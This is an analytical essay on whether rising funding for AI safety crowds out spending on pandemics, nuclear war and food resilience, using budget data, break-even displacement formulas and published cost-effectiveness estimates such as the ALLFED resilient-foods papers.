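The hearings on the 2027 nuclear budget don't show attention to AGI risk reducing funding for other existential risks. The Congressional Research Service lists the main topics from five of the hearings, held between 15 April and 13 May 2026.

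| Topic | Number of hearings |
|---|---|
| Making plutonium cores for warheads | 5 |
| Increases in the weapons budget | 4 |
| Cuts to the non-proliferation budget and staff | 1 |
| AI | 0 |

The list is selective, so members may have mentioned AI briefly. But warheads clearly took up much more of their attention than non-proliferation did.

These hearings can't show whether AI kept Congress from holding a separate hearing on nuclear risk or pandemics. A researcher could count hearings on each subject over the past ten years and check whether those on other catastrophes declined as those on AI increased. It would also help to split the count by committee, because a health committee that spends an afternoon on AI in medicine has less time for pandemics, while a commerce committee that does the same probably wouldn't have discussed pandemics anyway.

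Small measures need less of Congress's time because members can add them to a bill it considers every year instead of passing a separate law. For example, the House and Senate versions of the 2027 defence authorisation bill both include help to replace hospital machines that contain radioactive caesium, which a terrorist could use in a dirty bomb. A major new law on pandemics would probably need its own hearings and negotiations, so it would have to compete more with AI for time.

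### AI policy that helps with other risks

AI policy can also provide money or legal protection against other risks that governments might not have provided otherwise. The biosecurity section of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommends that federally funded research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also proposes a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, and a role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in testing AI models for national security risks.

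A screening rule costs the government little because suppliers and their customers pay for most of it, so it doesn't need to compete with vaccines for the health department's money. Screening would also reduce the risk of engineered pandemics that start without any help from AI.

Some of CAISI's new money would also go to biosecurity. NIST wants CAISI to test whether AI systems could help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight reports on advanced AI systems in 2027 instead of four. It doesn't say how much of the money will go to biological tests.

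The Department of Energy similarly requested $152 million more for nuclear counterterrorism, partly to study whether AI tools could help an adversary build a nuclear weapon or get around security rules. This is crowding in if concern about AI helped justify the increase. But AI is one of many reasons for the increase, including training, equipment and a new operations centre, so its share may be small.

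Other risks can lose this help when AI policy changes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also called for screening of synthetic DNA, and President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. The Action Plan brought back the idea of screening six months later, but other measures may not be restored. A small programme is also vulnerable when its agency has a different main purpose. The nuclear security agency received $20 million for a new biosecurity programme in 2023 and nothing for it in 2024.

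### The case for spending more on everything

Governments may not need to choose between these risks. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use would justify much more spending on AI, pandemics and nuclear war together.

They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

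1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17 per cent

Spread evenly over ten decades, this is about 1.85 per cent per decade. Shulman and Thornley count only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each person would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in one, which gives a risk of about 1.03 per cent. After allowing for people who would die of other causes first, they conclude that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

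The estimates are uncertain, and Shulman and Thornley call those for AI the most speculative. They also acknowledge that the risk may be lower this decade than later. But the case for the other risks doesn't depend on AI. If we repeat the calculation without AI, the chance of dying in a pandemic or nuclear war of this kind is still about 0.4 per cent.

Even small reductions in risk could be worth a lot. Suppose, as a rough example, that a programme lowers each American's ten-year risk from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. Among 340 million people, it would save 34,000 lives on average. If the government values each life at $10 million, somewhat less than American agencies typically use, the programme is worth $340 billion over the decade, or $34 billion a year. That is more than six times what the United States spends on non-proliferation and ASPR's three largest programmes combined. However,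 it is hard to know whether any programme would reduce the risk by that much.

Under this approach, a government should fund every programme whose benefits exceed its costs. Funding a good AI programme would then be no reason to reject a good pandemic programme, so the displacement rate would be zero. Shulman and Thornley's list of possible measures includes better protective equipment, safer laboratories and prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics.

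Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to one based on longtermism, which gives great weight to people who might live in the distant future. If it would be an overwhelming loss for those people never to exist, governments should impose extreme burdens on people today for tiny reductions in extinction risk. Most voters would reject that. Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on the interests of people alive today would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They would still let governments pay for refuges to help civilisation recover, up to the amount that people today are willing to spend on future generations.

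However, departments have to stay within their budget ceilings, whatever the analysis recommends. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* that health agencies put BARDA's needs for 2027 at $13.7 billion. The White House requested about a tenth of that, even including Project BioShield. ASPR (2026) acknowledges that its stockpile budget has not kept pace with the cost of everything the stockpile is supposed to hold. The agencies have an interest in asking for more, but the gap is too large to close by moving money between their programmes.

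Spending ceilings can rise, as the proposed increase for nuclear weapons shows. But the people who set them would have to accept Shulman and Thornley's argument, and Congress doesn't require spending programmes to pass a cost-benefit test. Regulations are easier to justify on cost-benefit grounds because American agencies already assess the costs and benefits of major rules, and a DNA-screening rule needs little public money.

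Within a fixed budget, cost-benefit analysis can only help a department choose between its own programmes. A health official could use it to decide whether new masks would save more lives than another vaccine. But even if both would do more good than testing AI models, she couldn't use CAISI's money to buy them.

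## When a shift of money raises or lowers total risk

When a foundation moves $10 million from nuclear work to AI safety, total existential risk falls if the AI work reduces risk more per dollar and rises if it reduces risk less. If some of the AI safety money is new, total risk can fall even when AI safety reduces risk less per dollar, because work on other risks loses less money than AI safety gains.

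### The break-even displacement rate

Let a be the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, and b the chance of one from some other risk, such as pandemics. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is:

survival = (1 − a)(1 − b)

Total risk is 1 minus this figure. Suppose the next dollar for AI safety lowers a by a tiny amount p, and the next dollar for the other risk lowers b by q. If the displacement rate is d, an extra AI dollar takes d dollars from the other risk, which changes survival in two ways:

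- AI risk falls by p, which raises survival by p(1 − b). The gain is p times (1 − b), not p alone, because preventing an AI catastrophe achieves nothing if the other catastrophe happens anyway.
- The other risk rises by dq, which lowers survival by dq(1 − a), for the same reason.

(Multiplying out the formula also gives a term dpq, which is small enough to ignore.) Total risk falls if the gain is larger than the loss. Dividing both by (1 − a)(1 − b) gives the condition:

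p / (1 − a) > d × q / (1 − b)

The two sides are equal at the break-even displacement rate:

break-even rate = [p / (1 − a)] ÷ [q / (1 − b)]

Extra AI money lowers total risk if the actual displacement rate is below this figure and raises it if the actual rate is above.

In this invented example, AI risk is 10 per cent, and $100 million removes 0.1 percentage points of it. The other risk is 1 per cent, and $100 million removes 0.2 points. The break-even rate is (0.1 / 0.90) ÷ (0.2 / 0.99), or about 0.55. The table shows what happens when AI safety gets another $100 million.

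| Displacement rate | AI risk | Other risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the money arrives | 10.0% | 1.00% | 10.90% |
| 0 | 9.9% | 1.00% | 10.80% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 1.06% | 10.86% |
| 0.55 | 9.9% | 1.11% | 10.90% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 1.20% | 10.98% |

A foundation with a fixed budget has a displacement rate of 1, so in this example it would raise total risk by moving money to AI. A new donor who displaces 30 cents for each dollar she gives to AI would lower total risk, but she would lower it further, to 10.72 per cent, by giving the $100 million to the other risk. So even when a low displacement rate can show that money for AI reduces total risk, the same money might reduce it more elsewhere.

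The same distinction applies to ALLFED. Suppose the growth of AI funding, which included an extra $183 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, caused all of ALLFED's $800,000 shortfall. With the risk levels in the example, a dollar for food resilience would have to remove about 250 times as much risk as an AI dollar for the two changes together to raise total risk. If it removed only twice as much, the two changes together would have lowered total risk, but the cut would still have been a mistake, because moving $800,000 of the new AI money to ALLFED would have lowered risk further.

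The break-even rate depends mostly on what a dollar buys in each field.

| Change to the example | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| $100 million removes 0.2 points of AI risk | 1.10 |
| $100 million removes 0.05 points of AI risk | 0.28 |
| $100 million removes 0.02 points of the other risk | 5.5 |
| AI risk is 50% | 0.99 |
| The other risk is 5% | 0.53 |

When the break-even rate is above 1, even a foundation with a fixed budget lowers total risk by moving money from other risks to AI safety. The rate can be negative, because AI safety money may backfire. People who feared AI helped found and fund some of the companies that now build it. If a grant adds more risk by speeding up dangerous AI than it removes by making AI safer, total risk falls only if the grant also brings in enough new money for work on the other risks.

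When there are several other risks, the gains and losses must be counted separately for each. Suppose each AI dollar brings 10 cents to biosecurity and takes 5 cents from food resilience. The displacement rate is −0.05, because the other risks gain 5 cents of funding overall. Their combined risk still rises if food resilience removes more than twice as much risk per dollar as biosecurity.

### How the risks combine

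Under the survival formula, spending on the larger risk raises overall survival more, even when a dollar removes the same number of percentage points from each risk. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an extreme case. If humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another, raising the 4 per cent to 9 is better than raising the 40 per cent to 80, because overall survival would be 3.6 per cent instead of 3.2.

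Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 people to divide money among risks to humanity's survival. Participants responded sensibly to how far money would reduce each risk, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers suggest showing decision makers complete budget allocations, each with its total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one.

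The effect is much smaller when the risks are small. In a discussion of the study, Elga calculated that if the chances of surviving two risks are 90 and 99 per cent, cutting the larger risk by one percentage point is worth only 10 per cent more than cutting the smaller one by the same amount. At 80 and 99 per cent, it is worth about 24 per cent more. In the worked example, accounting for the levels of risk raises the break-even rate only from 0.50 to 0.55. So two people who put AI risk at 5 and 20 per cent don't need to disagree much about displacement, unless they also disagree about how much risk a dollar spent on AI risk removes.

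Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) treats the importance of an existential risk as roughly the amount it contributes to total risk. Ord expects most pairs of risks to be positively correlated, because the same conditions can make both more likely. A confrontation between great powers, for instance, could lead to nuclear war and also push governments to deploy AI before it is safe. He recommends checking whether a conclusion survives under different assumptions about correlation. The worked example gives these results:

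| How the two catastrophes overlap | Total risk | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| They never threaten the same possible future | 11.0% | 0.50 |
| They are independent | 10.9% | 0.55 |
| Half of the other risk falls in futures that AI would destroy anyway | 10.5% | 1.0 |
| All of it does | 10.0% | No limit |

In the last row, cutting money for the other risk does not raise total risk, because AI would destroy the futures that money would have saved. Probably nobody believes the overlap is complete, but even a partial overlap can matter more than the exact size of either risk.

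Adding risks together also assumes that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains that this is usually a fair assumption, since each one destroys nearly all of humanity's potential. The assumption can fail for AI, because a catastrophe that created suffering on an enormous scale would be much worse than extinction. If AI is the most likely cause of such a catastrophe, the case for AI safety is stronger. But the EA Forum entry notes that AI could also help humanity achieve its potential, so a policy that lowered AI risk by abandoning the technology could lose benefits that total risk doesn't include.

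Total existential risk also leaves out disasters from which civilisation recovers. A nuclear war that killed two billion people would count only to the extent that it made recovery less likely. A funder who also wants to prevent those deaths should value nuclear and food work more highly and accept less money being moved away from it.

### Diminishing returns and a field's last organisations

In the example, a dollar removes the same amount of risk however much money a field has. But funders usually pay for the best projects first, so each further dollar for AI removes less risk, and each further dollar cut from the other field adds more. A shift toward AI can therefore lower total risk at first but raise it as more money moves.

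Suppose AI safety has $400 million a year and the other field has $100 million. At those levels, the returns are the invented ones from the worked example, but now the value of the next dollar halves whenever a field's funding doubles. If the displacement rate is 0.3, the next $104 million or so for AI safety lowers total risk by a combined 0.024 points or so. Each dollar after that raises it. Once AI safety has gained just over $190 million, total risk is back where it started, and the other field has lost nearly $60 million.

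The Principle of Proportionality in Ord's *The Precipice* fits this pattern. According to the principle, the world should spend on each risk in proportion to its contribution to total risk if all risks are equally easy to reduce, or if we don't know which are easier. *A Critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord never justifies the rule and that its apparent source offers it only as a conjecture. But the rule follows from logarithmic returns, for the same reason that a foundation with such returns makes grants in proportion to its weights.

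The essay's other, more serious objection is that work on AI may be less tractable than work on biological risks. Scientists understand biological risks fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, while nobody knows exactly how AI might go wrong or how to prevent it. If a dollar spent on AI risk removes half as much risk as the rule assumes, the break-even rate also halves.

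Even if the two risks are equally tractable, the answer depends on whose money we count. Suppose we use Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics, and assume that the value of the next dollar is proportional to the risk divided by the money already spent. If we count only Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants of $351 million for AI and $65 million for biosecurity, the break-even rate is about 0.67 biosecurity dollars lost per AI dollar gained. If we add the roughly $2.8 billion that the US government spent on its three main programmes for emergency drugs and vaccines, the rate is about 30. Counting all of that government money overstates spending on engineered pandemics, because much of it prepares for ordinary outbreaks and anthrax attacks, but leaving it all out makes biosecurity look more neglected than it is. Counting the money that AI companies spend on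 making their own models safe would lower the break-even rate.

A field's last organisations may be worth much more than this gradual curve implies. Suppose a field has shrunk to $10 million a year, and losing that money would scatter the only people who know how to do the work. If closing the field would add 0.1 points of risk, that is 1 point per $100 million, and the break-even rate falls to 0.11. An extra $100 million for AI would then raise total risk if it caused the closure and also took slightly more than another $1 million from similar work elsewhere.

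A group's closure matters most when nobody else can do its work and the risk is still there. Even the last group in a small field may add little, because governments have already taken over its work or because the work never reduced the risk much.

### When work on one risk changes another

*The Precipice* discusses "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one themselves, and "security factors", which make one less likely. Nuclear war, for example, could leave survivors less able to cope with a pandemic. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* still criticises the book, and the field generally, for treating AI, pandemics and nuclear war as nearly separate problems.

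We can account for these links without a new theory by adding up a dollar's effects on every risk, whichever risk a grant database lists it under. The table goes back to the original example and to constant returns, and the effects in it are again invented.

| Link between the risks | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| $100 million of AI safety work also removes 0.05 points of the other risk | 0.80 |
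| $100 million of work on the other risk also removes 0.05 points of AI risk | 0.43 |
| $100 million of work on the other risk also removes 0.1 points of a third risk, itself 1% | 0.37 |
| AI triples the other risk, and $100 million still removes a fifth of it | 0.18 |

The second row could describe tests that stop AI models from helping people build pathogens. A better understanding of how military AI fails could also reduce the risk of nuclear war. These effects make money for AI risk more valuable and raise the displacement rate funders should accept.

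Biosecurity fits the third row of the table. An AI system trying to kill or weaken humanity might use an engineered pathogen, and filters, masks and DNA screening could block that method. The effect in the table is small because these defenses would do nothing against other methods. Biosecurity also builds habits of international cooperation that governments might need in an AI crisis, though that benefit is harder to quantify.

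Food reserves and emergency crops help after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or a crop disease, as in the fourth row. *A Critique of The Precipice* argues that resilience should come before work on specific risks. It compares the problem to banking before 2008, when firms relied on their risk estimates and failed to prepare for events they had judged unlikely. It recommends protecting supplies of food, water, medicine and energy first, up to some acceptable level, and then spending on particular threats.

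Resilience has an advantage when nobody knows what will go wrong, but its value still depends on the disaster. Stored food would help survivors of a volcanic winter far more than it would help people facing a hostile AI that was looking for them. Deciding how much resilience is acceptable also still requires some estimate of how likely different disasters are.

The last row shows why concern about AI can be a reason to spend more on other risks. If the main obstacle to building a biological weapon is a lack of knowledge, controls on the ingredients achieve little. Once AI provides that knowledge, the same controls may be the best defence left. They could prevent the same share of a larger risk, or even a larger share. A funder who moved money out of biosecurity because AI had become more dangerous would then be cutting work that had become more useful.

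### Why economists can't value catastrophes one at a time

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) reaches a related conclusion by a different method. It measures the benefit of preventing a disaster as the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to prevent it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends prevention whenever that share exceeds the cost. The paper shows that this rule can be wrong when society faces several catastrophes, even if they are independent of one another.

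Their simplest example has two disasters, a flood and a plague, say, each certain to halve consumption at a future date. Consumption is 1 today. At the later date it will be 1 if society prevents both, 0.5 if it prevents one, and 0.25 if it prevents neither. Losing a given amount hurts more when people are poor, and in this example welfare is:

welfare = −(1 / consumption today + 1 / consumption later)

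Society would give up 40 per cent of consumption to prevent either disaster while the other still threatens. Suppose preventing each one costs 35 per cent. Each project passes the usual cost-benefit test, but the best choice is to carry out only one.

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
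| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

After paying to stop the flood, people are poorer, so any further cost hurts them more. They would give up at most 33 per cent of what they have left to stop the plague, but stopping it costs 35 per cent.

In their general model, disasters strike at random and can recur. Martin and Pindyck convert each cost and benefit into a change in welfare, K for the cost and B for the benefit. The benefits of several projects then add up, while their costs multiply. If society is already going to prevent disaster 1, it should prevent disaster 2 as well only if:

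B₂ / K₂ > 1 + B₁

The more society gains from preventing one disaster, the harder it is to justify preventing another. Choosing the best project and then the next best can also select the wrong projects. In another example, which has three disasters, society should prevent a particular one if it can prevent only one, but should prevent the other two if it can prevent two.

Martin and Pindyck also try rough figures for seven threats. With moderate aversion to risk, society should prevent a major viral epidemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With much stronger aversion, it should also prevent a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms, although preventing either of those alone would still be worth more than it costs. They call the numbers speculative, and the figures are more useful as a demonstration than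 as advice.

The result applies when the costs take a noticeable share of everyone's consumption, so it doesn't mean that present spending on AI safety makes biosecurity unaffordable. A billion dollars is about a thousandth of one per cent of the world's yearly output, and paying for AI safety hardly makes the world poorer. Foundations have to choose between AI safety and biosecurity for a different reason, which is that their own budgets are limited.

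Martin and Pindyck's disasters also leave survivors, which reverses one of the effects in the survival formula. In their model, the threat of a plague makes preventing a flood more valuable, because people who might be poor later have more reason to protect what they have. If the disasters would cause extinction, the threat of a second one lowers the value of preventing the first, because there may be nobody left to benefit. Nuclear war and pandemics could leave survivors or cause extinction, so a growing threat from AI could raise or lower the value of preventing them, depending on whether AI is more likely to impoverish people or to kill everyone.

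*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) extends the model to pandemics that kill part of the population and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. Society would give up more than 10 per cent of its consumption to avoid them, partly because it also faces the threat of economic disasters. The threat of pandemics likewise makes preventing economic disasters more valuable. So the two kinds of prevention still support each other when a disaster takes lives instead of income, as long as enough people survive.

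Martin and Pindyck's 2015 model can treat two disasters as a single threat when one policy prevents both. A project that isn't worth funding to prevent one disaster may be worth funding if it prevents two. On their figures, if society is strongly averse to risk, a separate programme is worthwhile for nuclear terrorism but not for bioterrorism. If the nuclear programme also stopped biological attacks, society would get that protection without paying for a second programme. Resilience work also reduces more than one risk, so an analyst who credits it with reducing only one will undervalue it.

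### If AGI arrives soon

Some people argue that if AGI is only a few years away, the comparison is unnecessary, because AGI will soon solve the other risks, kill everyone, or change the world so much that today's plans are useless. Researchers at Rethink Priorities have replied to each version of this argument.

In the hopeful version, AGI arrives in five years and permanently ends the other risk. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, only a twentieth of it comes before AGI. In the worked example, $100 million would then remove 0.01 points instead of 0.2, and the break-even rate would rise from 0.55 to 11. A 50% chance of this would still nearly double the rate, to about 1.05, so the argument can make a large difference even if a funder isn't sure that AGI will solve the other risks.

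The Rethink Priorities team doubts that intelligence alone would solve most of these problems. A new invention must still be made practical and reach people, which takes equipment, money and political support. For example, effective HIV treatments already exist, but political decisions in the United States have cut off funding to deliver them. The team suggests asking whether a project depends on technical, cultural, political or economic progress, and whether opponents will also have AI.

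On this test, AI seems able to speed up vaccine development, although attackers could also use it to design new pathogens. Nuclear arms control looks much harder to hand over to AI, because each government would have its own AI and its own reasons for distrust. Food resilience falls somewhere between the two, because ALLFED says the remaining work is mostly policy and economics, where AI's help is less certain.

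The years before and just after AGI could also be unusually dangerous. If half of the century's pandemic or nuclear risk falls in that period, work that takes effect in time keeps at least half of its value. The break-even rate would then be no higher than 1.10, even if AGI were certain to arrive in five years and eliminate the remaining risk. This favours stockpiling masks over funding scholarships for students who will start work in 2034. It also counts against slow research on AI safety, because results that arrive after AGI may be too late.

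The survival formula already accounts for the pessimistic version. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, preventing other catastrophes keeps 90 per cent of its value. It loses most of its value only if AI risk is very high. At 90 per cent, the break-even rate in the example would be about 5, provided that AI safety money still reduced AI risk by 0.1 points per $100 million. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is nearly certain may doubt that it would.

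According to the last version, funders should save their money until they can see what the world looks like after AGI. The team replies that other fields would lose their experts in the meantime, and that the same uncertainty affects AI safety, since future AI systems may differ so much from today's that current research no longer applies. The team also cites Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1951 that by the end of the century humanity would probably have died out, fallen back into barbarism or come under a single world government. He was wrong, and older work on diplomacy and international agreements still mattered in the nuclear age. One failed prediction is weak evidence about AGI, but it is a fair warning against abandoning all earlier work when a new technology arrives.

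Readers of the reply objected that it dealt mainly with the claim that other work is useless. A more moderate claim is that AGI reduces the value of that work by 50 to 90 per cent. In the worked example, a reduction of that size raises the break-even rate to between 1.1 and 5.5, which would justify moving money even within a fixed budget. The Rethink Priorities team agreed that it had focused on the extreme claim, and did not try to compare the overall value of AI work with that of other causes.

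The moderate claim is stronger, but it doesn't apply equally to every project. A 90 per cent cut may be about right for a vaccine that would take fifteen years to develop. It is much too large for a hotline that nuclear powers could open next year, and too large for a biosecurity project that becomes more valuable as AI improves.

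## Published estimates of what a dollar buys against each risk

The break-even displacement rate depends mostly on how much risk the next dollar removes in each field. Very few people have tried to compare this for AI and another risk. Researchers connected with ALLFED have made the most detailed estimates, which favour ALLFED's kind of work, at least for the first few million dollars.

### Two comparisons with AGI safety

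Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compared AGI safety with foods that people could produce after smoke or ash had blocked the sun. Examples include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The paper measures the benefit as a share of humanity's long-term potential. For food it is roughly:

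share saved = yearly chance of disaster × years the preparation lasts × share of the future lost × share of that loss prevented

One version of the model uses inputs from Anders Sandberg, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. On average, they are a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, 75 years of usefulness, a loss of 7 per cent of the future, and preparation that prevents 20 per cent of that loss:

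0.005 × 75 × 0.07 × 0.20 = about 0.5 per cent

Research and planning would cost about $40 million.

On the AI side, the average chance of an existential catastrophe is about 5.4 per cent. Doubling all AGI safety work would prevent 3 per cent of that risk, and 500 researchers would be doing the work by the time AGI arrives. Each new researcher adds 2.3 people to the field in the end. Because returns diminish, the first extra researcher does 1.4 times as much good as the average of the next 500. One more researcher therefore saves:

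0.054 × 0.03 ÷ 500 × 1.4 × 2.3 = about 0.001 per cent

A researcher costs $6 million over a career. On these averages, a dollar spent on food saves about 75 times as much of the future as a dollar spent on AGI safety.

These inputs are all uncertain, so the paper uses a Monte Carlo model, which gives each input a range instead of a single value. The model draws a value from every range, calculates the cost-effectiveness of both kinds of work, and repeats this 32,000 times. In Sandberg's version, food work is then only 10 times as cost-effective as AI safety work on average, down from 75 times. The drop probably reflects draws with very few AI safety researchers, in which adding one more is extremely valuable.

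A year earlier, in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) had applied the same method to disasters that stop industry, such as an extreme solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack, or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that destroy electronics. Preparation would cost $30 million to $50 million and would include tested instructions for making hand tools and a shortwave radio network. The network would have ten large stations and 4,000 receivers, with 80 per cent of the world's people within about 40 kilometres of a receiver.

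Each paper has a second version, based on Denkenberger's inputs and a survey or poll. For each kind of preparation, the table shows its cost-effectiveness as a multiple of AGI safety's, and the share of draws in which it is more cost-effective.

| Money for preparation | Survey or poll version | How often it wins | Sandberg's version | How often it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
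| Food, average over the programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| Food, last dollar of the programme | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |
| Loss of industry, next dollar | 5,000 | over 99% | 20 | 99% |
| Loss of industry, average | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| Loss of industry, last dollar | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |

(The food paper's preprint gives slightly higher percentages in its abstract, but the journal's abstract agrees with the table.)

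In Sandberg's version, preparing for a loss of industry is on average only a fifth as cost-effective as AGI safety, yet it is more cost-effective 76 per cent of the time. This can happen because AGI safety has a small chance of doing an enormous amount of good. Suppose a dollar of preparation always removes 2 units of risk, while a dollar of AGI safety removes 1 unit in three cases out of four and 40 in the fourth. Preparation does better 75 per cent of the time, but AGI safety removes about 11 units on average. For a funder who wants to reduce risk as much as possible, the averages are more useful than the percentages that lead both papers' abstracts.

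The ratios for the next dollar are very high because people had spent so little on resilient foods. Both papers assume logarithmic returns, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent. The 2022 paper puts past spending on resilient foods at under $1 million and compares it with $3 billion for AGI safety, the cost of those 500 researchers. If doubling either budget did equal good, that gap alone would make the next dollar for food 3,000 times as valuable as the next dollar for AGI safety. The survey version's ratio is only 400, which implies that doubling the food budget does about an eighth as much good as doubling the AGI safety budget.

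### Where the inputs came from

For the food paper, ALLFED sent a survey to 32 researchers on global catastrophic risk and got eight replies. Four came from people affiliated with ALLFED, and at least two from the paper's authors. On average, the eight thought that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 42 per cent of humanity's long-term potential, six times Sandberg's figure. For a sudden 10 per cent fall in world food production, they estimated a loss of 13 per cent of that potential, while Sandberg estimated 0.03 per cent.

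The 2021 paper used a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference, taken around a presentation on the subject. The answers imply that about $30 million of preparation would prevent 40 per cent of the long-term harm from a global loss of industry. Sandberg estimated that the same spending would prevent 3 per cent.

Denkenberger and his co-author Ross Tieman both listed ALLFED as an affiliation, so they were recommending funding for work that their own organisation does. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that ALLFED staff may overestimate both the harm from nuclear war and the value of preparing for it, and that the survey's wording may have encouraged favourable answers. Some of their other choices lower the estimated value of preparing backup food. The survey version counts only a nuclear war that starts by mistake, and neither version includes a war with China. Both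 also subtract a little in case a backup food plan weakens the pressure to reduce nuclear arsenals.

To test the food result, the authors set its inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AGI safety became the better use of the next dollar. This took three inputs in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. They didn't do the same for the AI inputs, some of which are at least as uncertain. For example, they assume that doubling AGI safety work would remove anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent of the risk.

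### What the critics said

*The Unjournal*, which publishes expert evaluations of research, chose *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for its first evaluation. Alex Bates, Anca Hanea and Scott Janzwood wrote the three reports, published in May 2023. One objection was that the paper doesn't include doing nothing as an option. A funder can't judge from a ratio alone whether either programme is worth its cost, because one can be 100 times better than another that achieves almost nothing.

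The authors replied that they had not meant to redirect money from AGI safety. This fits a draft of the 2021 paper, in which Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues say that AGI safety is more important overall and should get more money in total.

Nuño Sempere disagreed with ALLFED about specific inputs, including the chance that its projects would go over budget and how much good its work would do in a real disaster. Either input could change the result a lot. For example, if the food programme cost five times as much as planned, its average cost-effectiveness would fall to a fifth of the estimate.

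Other critics compared ALLFED's work with global health charities instead of AI safety. The 2022 paper cites a cost of $0.20 to $400 for each life saved by preparing for a 10 per cent food shortfall, against $900 to $7,000 for the global health programmes that GiveWell assesses. At the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the global health programmes cost about 280 times as much per life saved.

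ALLFED itself lists two lower estimates. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research found that the best option for nuclear and volcanic winters, campaigning for better policy, was about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical GiveWell charity. Vasco Grilo, who has worked for ALLFED as a contractor, guessed that the true cost-effectiveness is within the same order of magnitude as that of GiveWell's top charities. The three estimates range from roughly equal to GiveWell's charities to hundreds of times better, though they cover somewhat different projects.

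### Inputs that are now out of date

When it came out, the food paper put AGI safety funding at about $10 million a year. Coefficient Giving alone expects to give over $1 billion in 2026. The growth so far changes the paper's result less than one might expect, because the paper already compared food with AGI safety after $3 billion of spending. But at its current rate, Coefficient Giving would pass that total in three years, and each further doubling of total spending halves the value of the next dollar spent on AGI safety.

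Other inputs have moved the other way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended about $3.5 million for ALLFED since 2019, so total spending on resilience work is no longer below $1 million. Many people also now expect AGI much sooner, and the authors note that AGI would cut short the usefulness of resilient foods, either by destroying humanity or by providing better technology.

The table shows how some plausible updates would change food's advantage for the next dollar. The figures are simple rescalings, not new runs of the model.

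| Input | In the 2022 paper | Possible update | Effect on food's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending on AGI safety | $3 billion | $12 billion | Four times larger |
| Past spending on resilient foods | Under $1 million | $4 million | A quarter as large |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | About 5% | 10% | Half as large |
| Useful life of the work, survey version | 20 years | 10 years | Half as large |
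| Useful life of the work, Sandberg's version | 75 years | 10 years | About an eighth as large |

With all these changes, the ratio falls from 400 to 100 in the survey version and from 100 to about 7 in Sandberg's. The growth of AI funding favours food resilience, but the other changes outweigh that effect. Food resilience still comes out ahead in both versions, though assuming a 50 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe could bring Sandberg's ratio close to 1.

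If AI caused ALLFED's whole $800,000 shortfall, the extra $183 million for AI raised total risk only if a dollar for food removes more than about 229 times as much risk as a dollar for AI (about 250 times with the risk levels in the earlier worked example). The original survey ratio of 400 is above both thresholds, but the updated ratio of 100 is well below them.

### The cost of removing 0.01 percentage points of risk

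Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities estimated the cost-effectiveness of a project to demonstrate that food production could grow quickly in a nuclear winter. In the passage that ALLFED quotes, she calls the estimate "extremely rough" and puts the cost at about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk. She gives a 70 per cent chance that the true figure is between $2.2 million and $2.7 billion.

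The ranges in the 2022 paper can be converted to the same unit by treating a lost share of humanity's potential as existential risk.

| Work | Estimate | Cost of removing 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods | Survey version | $50,000 to $50 million |
| Resilient foods | Sandberg's version | $125,000 to $3.3 million |
| Demonstrating food production | Buhl | $2.2 million to $2.7 billion |
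| AGI safety after $3 billion | Denkenberger and colleagues | $10 million to $5 billion |

(Buhl's is a 70 per cent interval and the others are 90 per cent intervals, so hers would be wider still on the same basis.)

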